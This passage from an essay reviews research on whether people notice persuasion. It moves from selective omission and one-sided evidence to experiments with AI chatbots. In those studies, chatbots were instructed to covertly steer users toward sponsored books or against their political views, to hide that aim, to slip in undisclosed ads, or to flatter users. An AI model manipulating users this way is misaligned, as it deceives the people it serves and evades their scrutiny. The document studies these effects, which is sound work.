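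Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, develops its argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He accepts that people cannot tell from a face whether someone is lying, but argues that they mostly don't need to. They can ask whether a claim is plausible, whether the reasons for it are good, what the speaker stands to gain and how often the speaker has been right before. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has named familiar objects correctly than from someone who has named them wrongly.

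Judges in the lie-detection experiments had little of this information. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that the judges did not know the speakers' motives and had no time to gather more evidence. When people describe lies they have discovered in everyday life, they seldom mention the liar's behaviour. They usually found out days or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. The 54% accuracy rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people eventually discover that they were lied to.

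Accuracy also improves when judges know something about the subject. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes an experiment in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. In several other experiments, useful context raised accuracy to as much as 75%. Levine disagrees with Sperber and Mercier about the default but reaches much the same practical conclusion. He recommends judging what a person says against what one already knows or can find out.

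This is good evidence that people can judge content, but to do so they need knowledge that they may lack. Someone hearing about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as a judge in the laboratory, and is also the person most likely to need someone else's argument. Listeners who don't know the subject may also miss inaccurate claims from an AI persuader. And people judge plausibility by how well a claim fits their existing beliefs, which can be wrong. Mercier cites research on Nazi radio propaganda, which seems to have increased antisemitism where it was already common and to have backfired where it was not. Listeners who already held the prejudice found the broadcasts plausible.

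Track records help when listeners learn whether a speaker was right, as they often do with weather forecasts but seldom with career advice. A persuader can exploit this difference. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the craftiest liars build a reputation for honesty by telling the truth about trivial matters, and lie when the reward is largest. For instance, a financial adviser might be scrupulous about fees, which clients can check on a statement, and then recommend a bad pension that pays the adviser well. Clients might not learn for thirty years that it was a bad choice.

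## Do people notice what an argument leaves out?

The financial adviser could also sell the bad pension without saying anything false, just by leaving out its drawbacks. A simple calculation shows how much difference such omissions can make.

Suppose a clinic promotes a treatment that may or may not work. If it works, 70% of patients recover, and if it doesn't, 50% recover anyway. A reader with no idea whether it works starts at even odds. The clinic has treated ten patients, and its leaflet accurately describes three of them, all of whom recovered.

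At face value, each recovery is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the treatment works. Three recoveries multiply the odds by 1.4³, or about 2.74, which raises the reader's probability that the treatment works from 50% to 73%. That update would be correct if the clinic had picked the three patients at random. But suppose the clinic would have described three recoveries whenever it had at least three. With ten patients, it would almost certainly have three real recoveries to describe whether or not the treatment works (the chance is 99.8% if it does and 94.5% if it doesn't). The leaflet then multiplies the odds by only 0.998/0.945, or about 1.06, so the reader should end up at 51%.

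The right correction depends on facts the leaflet does not contain. If the clinic had treated only five patients, the same rule would give 63%, and if it had treated only three, the rule would give the full 73%. A clinic that picked three patients at random, and happened to pick three who recovered, could print the same leaflet.

### Reading silence as bad news

In theory, an audience can defeat this kind of selection by assuming the worst about whatever a persuader leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each restaurant can display its grade or hide it but cannot fake it. Restaurants with a 5 will display it. Customers then know that a restaurant with no sign has a 4 at best and 2.5 on average, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying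 their grade too. The average for the rest falls to 2, so restaurants with a 3 display theirs, and then those with a 2 do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the worst restaurants have no sign and customers can safely read a missing sign as a 1.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction with a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

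The argument also holds only if the audience knows the persuader has something to disclose. Customers know that every restaurant has a grade, but the clinic's readers may not know how many patients it has treated. Even if they do, assuming the worst can mislead them. A reader who knows there were ten patients, and assumes the seven left out all failed to recover, will put the chance that the treatment works at 7%. That is correct if the clinic had room to describe every recovery. If it had room for only three, the correct answer is still 51%, and the suspicious reader is further off than the trusting one who said 73%.

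### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

Perhaps people do better when somebody tells them plainly that they are getting half the story. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) made the one-sidedness as obvious as they could. They gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a drugstore manager told a union representative, David Thornton, to stop talking to staff on the shop floor. Thornton refused, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and Thornton sued for false arrest.

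Some students read the background and one side's arguments. Others, the "jurors", read both sides and voted. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded the students who had seen one side that the jurors had seen both. The arguments added no facts to the background, so even students who had read only Thornton's side knew that the union contract allowed the manager's request. This was the store's main defence, and they only had to think of it.

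Students who saw the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors' predictions averaged 11.3. Students also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number. The range was 10.4 votes wide for those who had seen one side and 11.1 for the jurors, so people with less information were slightly more confident. But those who saw only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, and those who saw only the defendant's side were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the information is, and one side's case is usually more consistent than two opposing ones.

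The gap of 2.8 votes is modest, but it grew to 4.9 in a later experiment in which actors playing lawyers argued two of the cases on video for nearly four minutes each. In the first experiment, the gap was also larger for disputes in which the two sides' arguments were about equally persuasive, though six disputes are too few to establish that pattern firmly. If it holds, one-sided evidence misleads people most on close questions, where they most need to hear the other side.

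A small prompt greatly reduced the effect of seeing only one side. In the last experiment, half of the 149 students first rated whether the arguments they hadn't seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had. The gap between those who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's was 7.1 votes without this prompt and 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so they did not think the other side had a poor case. Brenner and colleagues conclude that people mostly fail to consider the other side's case at all unless something makes them. However, the students were predicting other people's votes, so the experiment doesn't show how far the arguments changed their own opinions.

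### Numbers that never come to mind

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) designed a task in which the right correction for missing information can be calculated. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An "information source" then showed at least three of the other five, including every number on the same side of 100 as the guess. Any number not shown was therefore on the opposite side. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

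In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers were both below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group saw the same four numbers, plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, and gave a median answer of 110. The median was 120 among participants who had to think of the missing numbers themselves. Over all eight rounds, the mistakes cut participants' expected earnings for their estimates from €10.32 to €6.33.

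Most participants did not make the halfway correction that the median of 120 might suggest. Enke placed each participant on a scale from 0 (correcting fully) to 1 (simply averaging the visible numbers). Only about half answered consistently enough to have a stable position, but 87% of those were at exactly 0 or 1. The participants at 1 apparently didn't realize there was a problem to correct.

Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The selection rule does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, because many participants again just averaged the numbers on the screen when the computer showed four of eight at random. This random selection left no slant to correct, but the missing four numbers still had an expected average of 100, which should have pulled estimates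 towards 100.

People also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to work with. Some participants saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Any missing number was 70 for both groups. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy with the information they can see have less attention for what is missing. Enke tested this only with numbers, but if it is also true of arguments, a writer could distract readers from a gap just by giving them plenty of detail to think about.

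Participants who first made six practice estimates, and were told the true average each time, neglected the missing numbers as much as anyone else. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source did not show did help, cutting average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Repeated feedback did matter in the game that Jin and colleagues ran, where receivers were too trusting only without it. Those receivers could see that the sender had stayed silent, and could learn what silence tends to mean. Enke's participants saw a screen full of numbers, and learning that an estimate was too high would not have told them why.

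Selection neglect also appears when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in a game where investors learned from other people's results. The bias was worse when those people were more sophisticated, presumably because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so their results look better.

In both the lawsuit and the number experiments, people overlooked a gap that they knew about, and a brief reminder corrected much of the resulting error. But these people already had what they needed to make the correction. Brenner's students had the background facts, and Enke's participants knew how the source chose its numbers. A patient reading the clinic's leaflet lacks both, as does someone who reads a general warning that a chatbot may select its facts.

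### Misleading people who have all the facts

A persuader can also mislead people who have all the facts, by suggesting how to interpret them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, developed a mathematical theory of this, which assumes that people find an interpretation more convincing the better it explains what they already know has happened. The persuader then faces a trade-off, because the interpretations that fit the facts best tend to change people's beliefs less. The theory also implies that a persuader with several listeners does better with private, tailored messages than with one message for everyone.

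Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the idea with investors and financial advisors. Both saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success could have changed only then. Investors tried to estimate the current chance of success, and their advisor sent them a message stating when the chief executive had changed and what the chances were before and after. Some advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and others if it was accurate. Investors did not know which kind of advisor they had.

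One record that Barron and Fries use to illustrate the theory has failures in years 1, 4 and 9 and successes in the other seven. Suppose the chief executive really changed after year 8, and the chance of success dropped from 75% to 50%. An advisor who wants the investor to be optimistic can claim that the change came after year 4, and that the chance of success rose from one half to five sixths. The investor can test each account by asking how probable it makes this exact record:

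- true account: 0.75⁶ × 0.25² × 0.5² ≈ 0.0028
- false account: 0.5⁴ × (5/6)⁵ × (1/6) ≈ 0.0042

The false account fits the record about one and a half times as well as the true one, so an investor who carefully compares both with the record will prefer the false one. The advisor has an unfair advantage because they saw the record before choosing the account. They can tailor an invented account to every chance run of good or bad years, while the true account is limited to the actual date and odds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a wrong model is often more persuasive because it fits better.

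Advisors in the experiment shifted their claims about the current chance of success in the direction that paid them, then adjusted the date and the earlier chance of success to keep the account plausible. Investors whose advisors had a reason to mislead them ended up further from the truth than those whose advisors wanted them to be accurate. This happened even when investors knew their advisor had no extra information. A strategically sophisticated investor would have ignored such an advisor.

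Barron and Fries also showed investors two accounts, the true one and one written by an advisor, and asked which was closer to the truth. Investors chose the advisor's 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Part of that failure was probably unavoidable, since a false account can fit ten years of results better than the true one. But the result also means that checking an argument against the known facts, though generally good advice, gives little protection against someone who has tailored the argument to those facts. Barron and Fries tried three changes to the experiment that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

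Competition was more promising. Advisors made less biased claims when they knew the investor would also see a rival account that fitted the record well, because a far-fetched claim would have lost to it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam are less hopeful. In their theory, competition pushes persuaders towards accounts that fit the past almost too well and leave people believing roughly what they believed before, so they learn little from the data. An opponent who supplies missing facts, as supporters of debate hope an AI debater will, might be more useful than one who only reinterprets the facts everyone has.

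### A judge who knows how the evidence was chosen

All of these audiences made some kind of mistake. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a persuader can also sway a perfectly logical audience that is fully aware of what the persuader is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, though only 30% are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but has to report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and how often it goes wrong.

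Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
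| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that 30 of those 60 are innocent.

The prosecutor has not deceived the judge. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, how the prosecutor designed the evidence and how likely each defendant is to be guilty, so there is nothing left to detect. The investigation still produces twice as many convictions as a perfect one would, and the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

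The size of the prosecutor's advantage depends on how sure the judge must be to convict. Criminal courts demand far more than even odds, and if the judge had to be 90% sure, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions instead of 60. Even then, about three of those convicted would be innocent, and the judge would know it. The judge's full awareness does not remove the advantage, because the prosecutor controls which evidence exists. Removing it would require someone else, such as the defence, to be able to order a test.

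## Do people know when an argument has changed their mind?

Someone who can't tell how a persuader chose the evidence might still notice that it changed their mind, for example that they opposed a power station last week and now support it. To notice this, they need to remember accurately what they thought last week, but they don't need to know the persuader's motives or which facts were left out.

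In an experiment that Bem and McConnell published in 1970, students wrote essays against their own view of how much control students should have over university courses. Some then gave their current opinion, while others tried to recall the one they had given a week earlier. The two sets of answers were much alike, so the students trying to remember their old opinion were mostly describing their new one.

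Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found the same error in people who had read a one-sided text. At the start of a term, students rated how firmly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Two to three months later, 128 of those with clear opinions read about 1,900 words of research that they knew favoured one side. They then gave their current belief and tried to recall their earlier answer. A second experiment, with 117 students, was similar. The averages below are for students whose text contradicted their original view, on a scale where 1 is the strongest form of that view and 5 is "unsure".

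| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start of term | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| Belief after reading | 4.02 | 3.92 |
| Starting belief, as recalled | 3.58 | 3.48 |

These students' beliefs had moved by almost 1.8 points, but they remembered their old beliefs as only 0.4 points away from their new ones. Some of that gap has nothing to do with persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Students who read a text supporting their beliefs also moved towards the middle, and they too remembered their old beliefs as milder than they had been. Compared with that group, students who read an opposing text changed their beliefs by about 1.4 points more and misremembered their old beliefs by about 0.9 points more. The extra error in memory was therefore roughly two-thirds the size of the extra change in belief.

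One explanation, from the psychologist Michael Ross, is that people infer their old opinions from their current ones, assuming that they are fairly consistent. The students' original beliefs may also have been weak, since few of them had children. People might remember a change better on a subject they had argued about for years. Careful reading didn't seem to help. Students who recognised more of the text's sentences afterwards were no better at recalling their old beliefs, though the groups were small.

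People can fail to notice that an argument changed their views, and they can also report changes that did not happen. Wolfe and Williams point to studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. Many said their views had become more extreme, but measurements taken before and after reading mostly did not show this.

### "It works on other people"

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Researchers have since found the effect with many kinds of messages, including adverts and political news. It tends to shrink or reverse when being influenced seems admirable, as with a public health campaign.

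The gap could arise because people overestimate how easily others are swayed or because they underestimate how easily they themselves are. To test which, Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories*, compared two groups of students. One group read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then rated how much they and their classmates agreed with the theories now and how much they had agreed before reading. The other group rated their agreement without reading anything, which provided a baseline. The readers estimated their classmates' change accurately but underestimated their own.

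People may believe they are hard to persuade partly because they misremember their past opinions. Someone who recalls always having held much the same views will remember few times when anyone changed their mind, and could reasonably hold that belief.

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to correct people's belief that they are invulnerable to persuasion. They taught students to distinguish adverts that cite a real expert from adverts that present someone without relevant expertise as an authority. In one experiment, they told some students that they were vulnerable to the second kind. Other students rated such an advert and then looked back at their ratings. The researchers pointed out that if these students had found the advert even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students were the most resistant to similar adverts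 afterwards, while telling students they were vulnerable had much less effect. The students who looked back could see their own ratings, so they did not have to rely on memory.

### Judging which message persuades more

Designers of health campaigns often show people several draft messages, ask which is the most persuasive, and use the winner. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe, 2018) tested this practice by reviewing 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both the ratings and the actual effects. The message rated more persuasive was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Judges in the lie-detection experiments would do about as well at picking out the lie from one lie and one truth.

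Some evidence also seems to favour the ratings. *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) concluded that such ratings are valuable for designing campaigns. Across 40 cases, people's ratings of a message had an average correlation of 0.41 with its apparent effect on them. But this correlation compares people, whereas a campaign designer needs to compare messages. An invented example with two anti-smoking adverts, each shown to three smokers, illustrates the difference.

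| | Rated persuasiveness | Increase in intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Advert A | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |
| Advert B | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) |

Over all six smokers, the correlation between rating and effect is 0.83. Yet a designer who used the ratings to choose between the adverts would choose A, which works less well. This can happen if ratings depend mostly on the smoker rather than the advert. People who are already thinking of quitting may find any anti-smoking advert persuasive and then quit, regardless of how much the advert helped. In several studies, smokers who already planned to quit rated such adverts more highly. O'Keefe compared messages instead of people across 35 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.05 between ratings and effects.

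Some campaign researchers still defend the ratings, and people may rate messages more accurately when the messages differ greatly in quality. But the results are a serious problem for any method that measures influence by asking people about it. A company that asks users how persuasive its chatbot is will learn how persuasive it seems to them. To find out how much the chatbot changes opinions, the company would have to measure users' opinions before and after a conversation and compare the change with that of similar people who did not have one.

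### Ratings of AI persuaders

In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a chatbot that took one side. They rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it did not.

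The result is partly expected, since "persuasive" can simply mean "makes a good case", and people tend to think that of arguments they already accept. Eder and colleagues note that only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, with no room to move further. However, everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot that took a side, so there was no comparison group to show how much opinions would have changed anyway. People with strong opinions tend to give milder ones when asked again, which here would look like movement towards a chatbot that disagreed with them. The opinion changes may therefore overstate how much better disagreement works.

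Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with an AI model for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead. Relative to the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model had instructions to defend that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it had the opposite instructions. With no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Participants nevertheless found the three versions about equally persuasive.

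Their ratings depended more on how agreeable the model was. A second model identified the conversations in which the first had flattered participants' views or softened its disagreement until it was barely disagreement. Participants rated these conversations 1.7 points more persuasive than the others, but their opinions changed about as much as in the others. The finding about opinions is weak, and much less certain than the one about ratings. The model behaved this way in around nine conversations out of ten, which left few for comparison, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.4 points, as large as the whole shift towards "too far".

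### "The facts persuaded me"

People who know that they have changed their minds can usually say why, but their explanations may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a well-known demonstration in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with whatever reason seems plausible, much as an outside observer would. Someone won over by a chatbot's friendliness may likewise say that the facts persuaded them, because that reason is very plausible and more flattering.

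*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is an unusually good test of such explanations. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, each discussed the theory with an AI model that disputed it. Afterwards, people whose confidence had fallen explained what had persuaded them, and they overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. The researchers had also randomly varied the model's instructions, so they could compare these explanations with what actually changed people's confidence.

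| Instructions to the model | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Persuade, as in earlier studies | 10.9 |
| Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Taking away evidence and reasoning removed most of the effect. The model told to inform made much less effort to build rapport but was about as persuasive as the usual version. Participants also did not credit evidence automatically. Only 5% of those who talked to the model without evidence praised its facts or logic, compared with 35% of the others. Their explanations were therefore broadly right, unlike the shoppers'.

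"The facts" may still be too simple an explanation. The instruction to avoid evidence also ruled out logical argument and alternative explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning. Across 1,963 conversations in this experiment and a second one, beliefs did not change more in conversations with more specific factual claims. They did change more in conversations with a larger share of logical points, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. These are only correlations, but they suggest that participants may have attributed to facts some of the persuasion that came from reasoning.

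The experiment also tests explanations for the group as a whole, not for individuals. Some participants denied that the model had persuaded them, although their confidence had fallen slightly. Others, whose confidence had not fallen, said they already agreed with the model, even though it had argued against their view.

Even when people correctly explain why they changed their minds, their explanation is little evidence of whether the persuasion was fair. Someone convinced by false or selected facts is right to say that those facts persuaded them. The investors who preferred a misleading account of a company's record could truthfully have said that it fitted the facts.

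### Does it matter if nobody notices?

One could object that changing one's mind without noticing is harmless if the argument was sound. Few people could say when they came to believe that smoking causes cancer, or who convinced them, and they are no worse off. If a good leaflet convinces someone to trust the measles vaccine and they forget they ever doubted it, they have lost very little.

The conspiracy study gives this objection some support. Costello and colleagues used a web-searching AI model to judge how true each theory was, and it rated about 70% of those in the first experiment as false or mostly false. When the persuading model had its usual instructions, confidence in these theories fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all theories. When it had to avoid evidence, confidence in them fell by only 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for all theories. People seem to have responded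 to evidence partly according to how good it was, whether or not they could have described the process.

But the AI model argued against every theory, including the 7.5% that were plausible or mostly true. People it talked out of one of those would have good reason to reconsider later, but they would first need to know that the conversation had changed their mind. The same goes for someone who reads the one-sided text about the power station and later learns who wrote it. If they remember having always supported the plant, they will see nothing to reconsider. Writing down their opinion before hearing an argument would solve the memory problem, but it wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement.

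## Do people notice when a chatbot is steering them?

A chatbot can steer people when they are not expecting an argument. For example, when someone asks for a good thriller, the same sentences that help them choose can also influence the choice on a seller's behalf. The chatbot picks which books to mention and how to describe them, and the person never sees what it would have written without a sponsor.

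In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 American readers of ebooks. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and chose one to receive. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. A second talked to a chatbot that also put them first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. One of these groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was also told to hide its aim.

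| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so listing these books first made little difference, while persuasion made a large difference. The five AI models behind the chatbots did not differ significantly. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

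The persuasive chatbot did most of this without lying, and its praise was rarely demonstrably false. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of the others, and much more enthusiastic. It attached caveats to the other books far more often, and dismissed many of them in a flat phrase. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot talked down or neglected the alternatives, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Any one caveat could have been sound advice, so to see the slant, a customer would have to compare how the chatbot treated all the books, and people looking for something to read have little reason to do that.

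### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero.

The score therefore mixes noticing bias with identifying the right books. If everyone in a group reported bias and named books at random, the group would average about 20%, which is higher than the 17.9% scored by people who used the persuasive chatbot. Their score was low because 78% of them reported no bias. Among those who did report bias, about 80% of answers about which books were sponsored were correct.

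The experiments also had no group without sponsored books, so the data contain no true false-alarm rate. Even someone who complained of bias on the search page was right in a sense, because the page put sponsored books first. The neutral chatbot is the nearest substitute, and treating its 10.7% as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.48 for the persuasive chatbot, close to the 0.51 of Ana and Ben, and about 0.19 for the chatbot that hid its aim. People were also reluctant to report anything, as with the native advert for a bank, with a c of about 1.0 for the persuasive chatbot.

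Even with labels and a warning, 60% of participants reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some participants may also have reasonably thought that a chatbot that declares its sponsors isn't biased.

The researchers then offered everyone one dollar in place of the book, and more than 60% of every group took it. After revealing which books were sponsored, they offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it, but of the roughly 152 who had kept one after talking to the persuasive chatbot, 26 (about one in six) now took the money. The others may still have objected to being steered, but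 it probably did them little harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were probably no worse than the rest. A real seller might instead promote whichever book earns the most.

### Adverts that make a chatbot seem more helpful

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe an experiment in which they asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no adverts, one that slipped in undisclosed adverts, or one that labelled its adverts. For instance, a request for a diet and exercise plan could produce a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

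The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. Yet *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that participants found answers with undisclosed adverts more credible and helpful than answers without any. When the adverts were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although 49% of that group noticed no adverts. Participants generally noticed the product mentions but did not necessarily think of them as advertising. This mistake is easy to make because a helpful chatbot with no sponsor might also recommend a calorie-tracking app.

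### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Political persuasion is harder to slip into a conversation than a book recommendation is when a shopper has asked about books, because most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested political persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week on any subject.

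For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against stealth group members' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was instructed to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. In the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

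The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The stealth chatbot found an opening to raise basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more opportunities. The arguments also had little effect on people who did receive them, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

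This experiment tests noticing better than the book experiments do, because the comparison group used a chatbot that was not promoting anything. The stealth group agreed slightly more that the service was "trying to persuade" them, by 0.13 standard deviations, or about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They also rated it as feeling more biased, by 0.12. These averages don't show how many people noticed, since they could come from a few people who were certain or many who felt a little uneasy.

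Participants who had the overt conversation were more likely to recognize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their agreement with that statement was 1.55 standard deviations higher than among those who chatted about autumn. The overt conversation still changed their minds on average.

### What hiding costs

Both studies compare persuasion with and without concealment, so they allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect a persuader loses by hiding its aim. The researchers did not report the reductions below, which are calculated from their published results. For the book experiments, the gains are relative to the neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot in the "not hidden" column was not instructed to conceal its aim, but it did not announce it either.

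| | Not hidden | Hidden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: gain in sponsored choices (points) | 34.4 | 13.8 | 60% |
| Books: gain in detection score (points) | 14.3 | 5.9 | 59% |
| Basic income: change in attitudes (SD) | 0.36 | 0.034 | 91% |
| Basic income: rise in "trying to persuade" (SD) | 1.55 | 0.13 | 92% |

Within each study, hiding the persuader's aim reduced influence and suspicion by about the same proportion, as one would expect if hiding mostly means persuading less hard. The conversations fit this explanation. When the book chatbot had to hide its aim, the extra length of its sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29, and it largely stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. In the other study, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations and 212 in overt ones.

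The close match between the percentages is partly luck, because the estimates behind them are imprecise. The gain of 5.9 points in detection could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 10.3, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 90%. The stealth effect on attitudes could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The book researchers tested the persuasive chatbot in January and the one hiding its aim in February, so people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, although both groups were recruited the same way.

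The ratings in the second study are even harder to compare because the stealth group rated a service they had used for weeks, while the others rated a conversation they had just finished. The 91% reduction in influence also includes the effect of waiting for the subject to come up. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot hidden instructions to defend social media and paid participants to discuss it. Compared with a chatbot that gave both sides, this moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the stealth chatbot did in eight weeks. Hiding the persuasion probably reduces its influence less when people bring up the subject themselves, as they do when they ask which book to buy.

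Whether a persuader should bother hiding its persuasion depends on what happens if it gets caught. In the book experiments, there was little penalty. Participants rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot as highly as with the neutral one, and the persuasive chatbot sold the most sponsored books, so a seller interested only in that day's sales would have had no reason to hide the persuasion.

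Velez and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to avoid manipulating users, who may leave a chatbot that does so. Their stealth group was slightly less willing to keep using the service or to recommend it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. However, the group trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the payments would have encouraged them to keep going. A company worried about its reputation might well hide the steering and accept a smaller gain. With the concealed book chatbot, sponsored choices were still 13.8 points higher than with the neutral one, while the share of people reporting bias was only 4 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

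### Hidden aims and visible tactics

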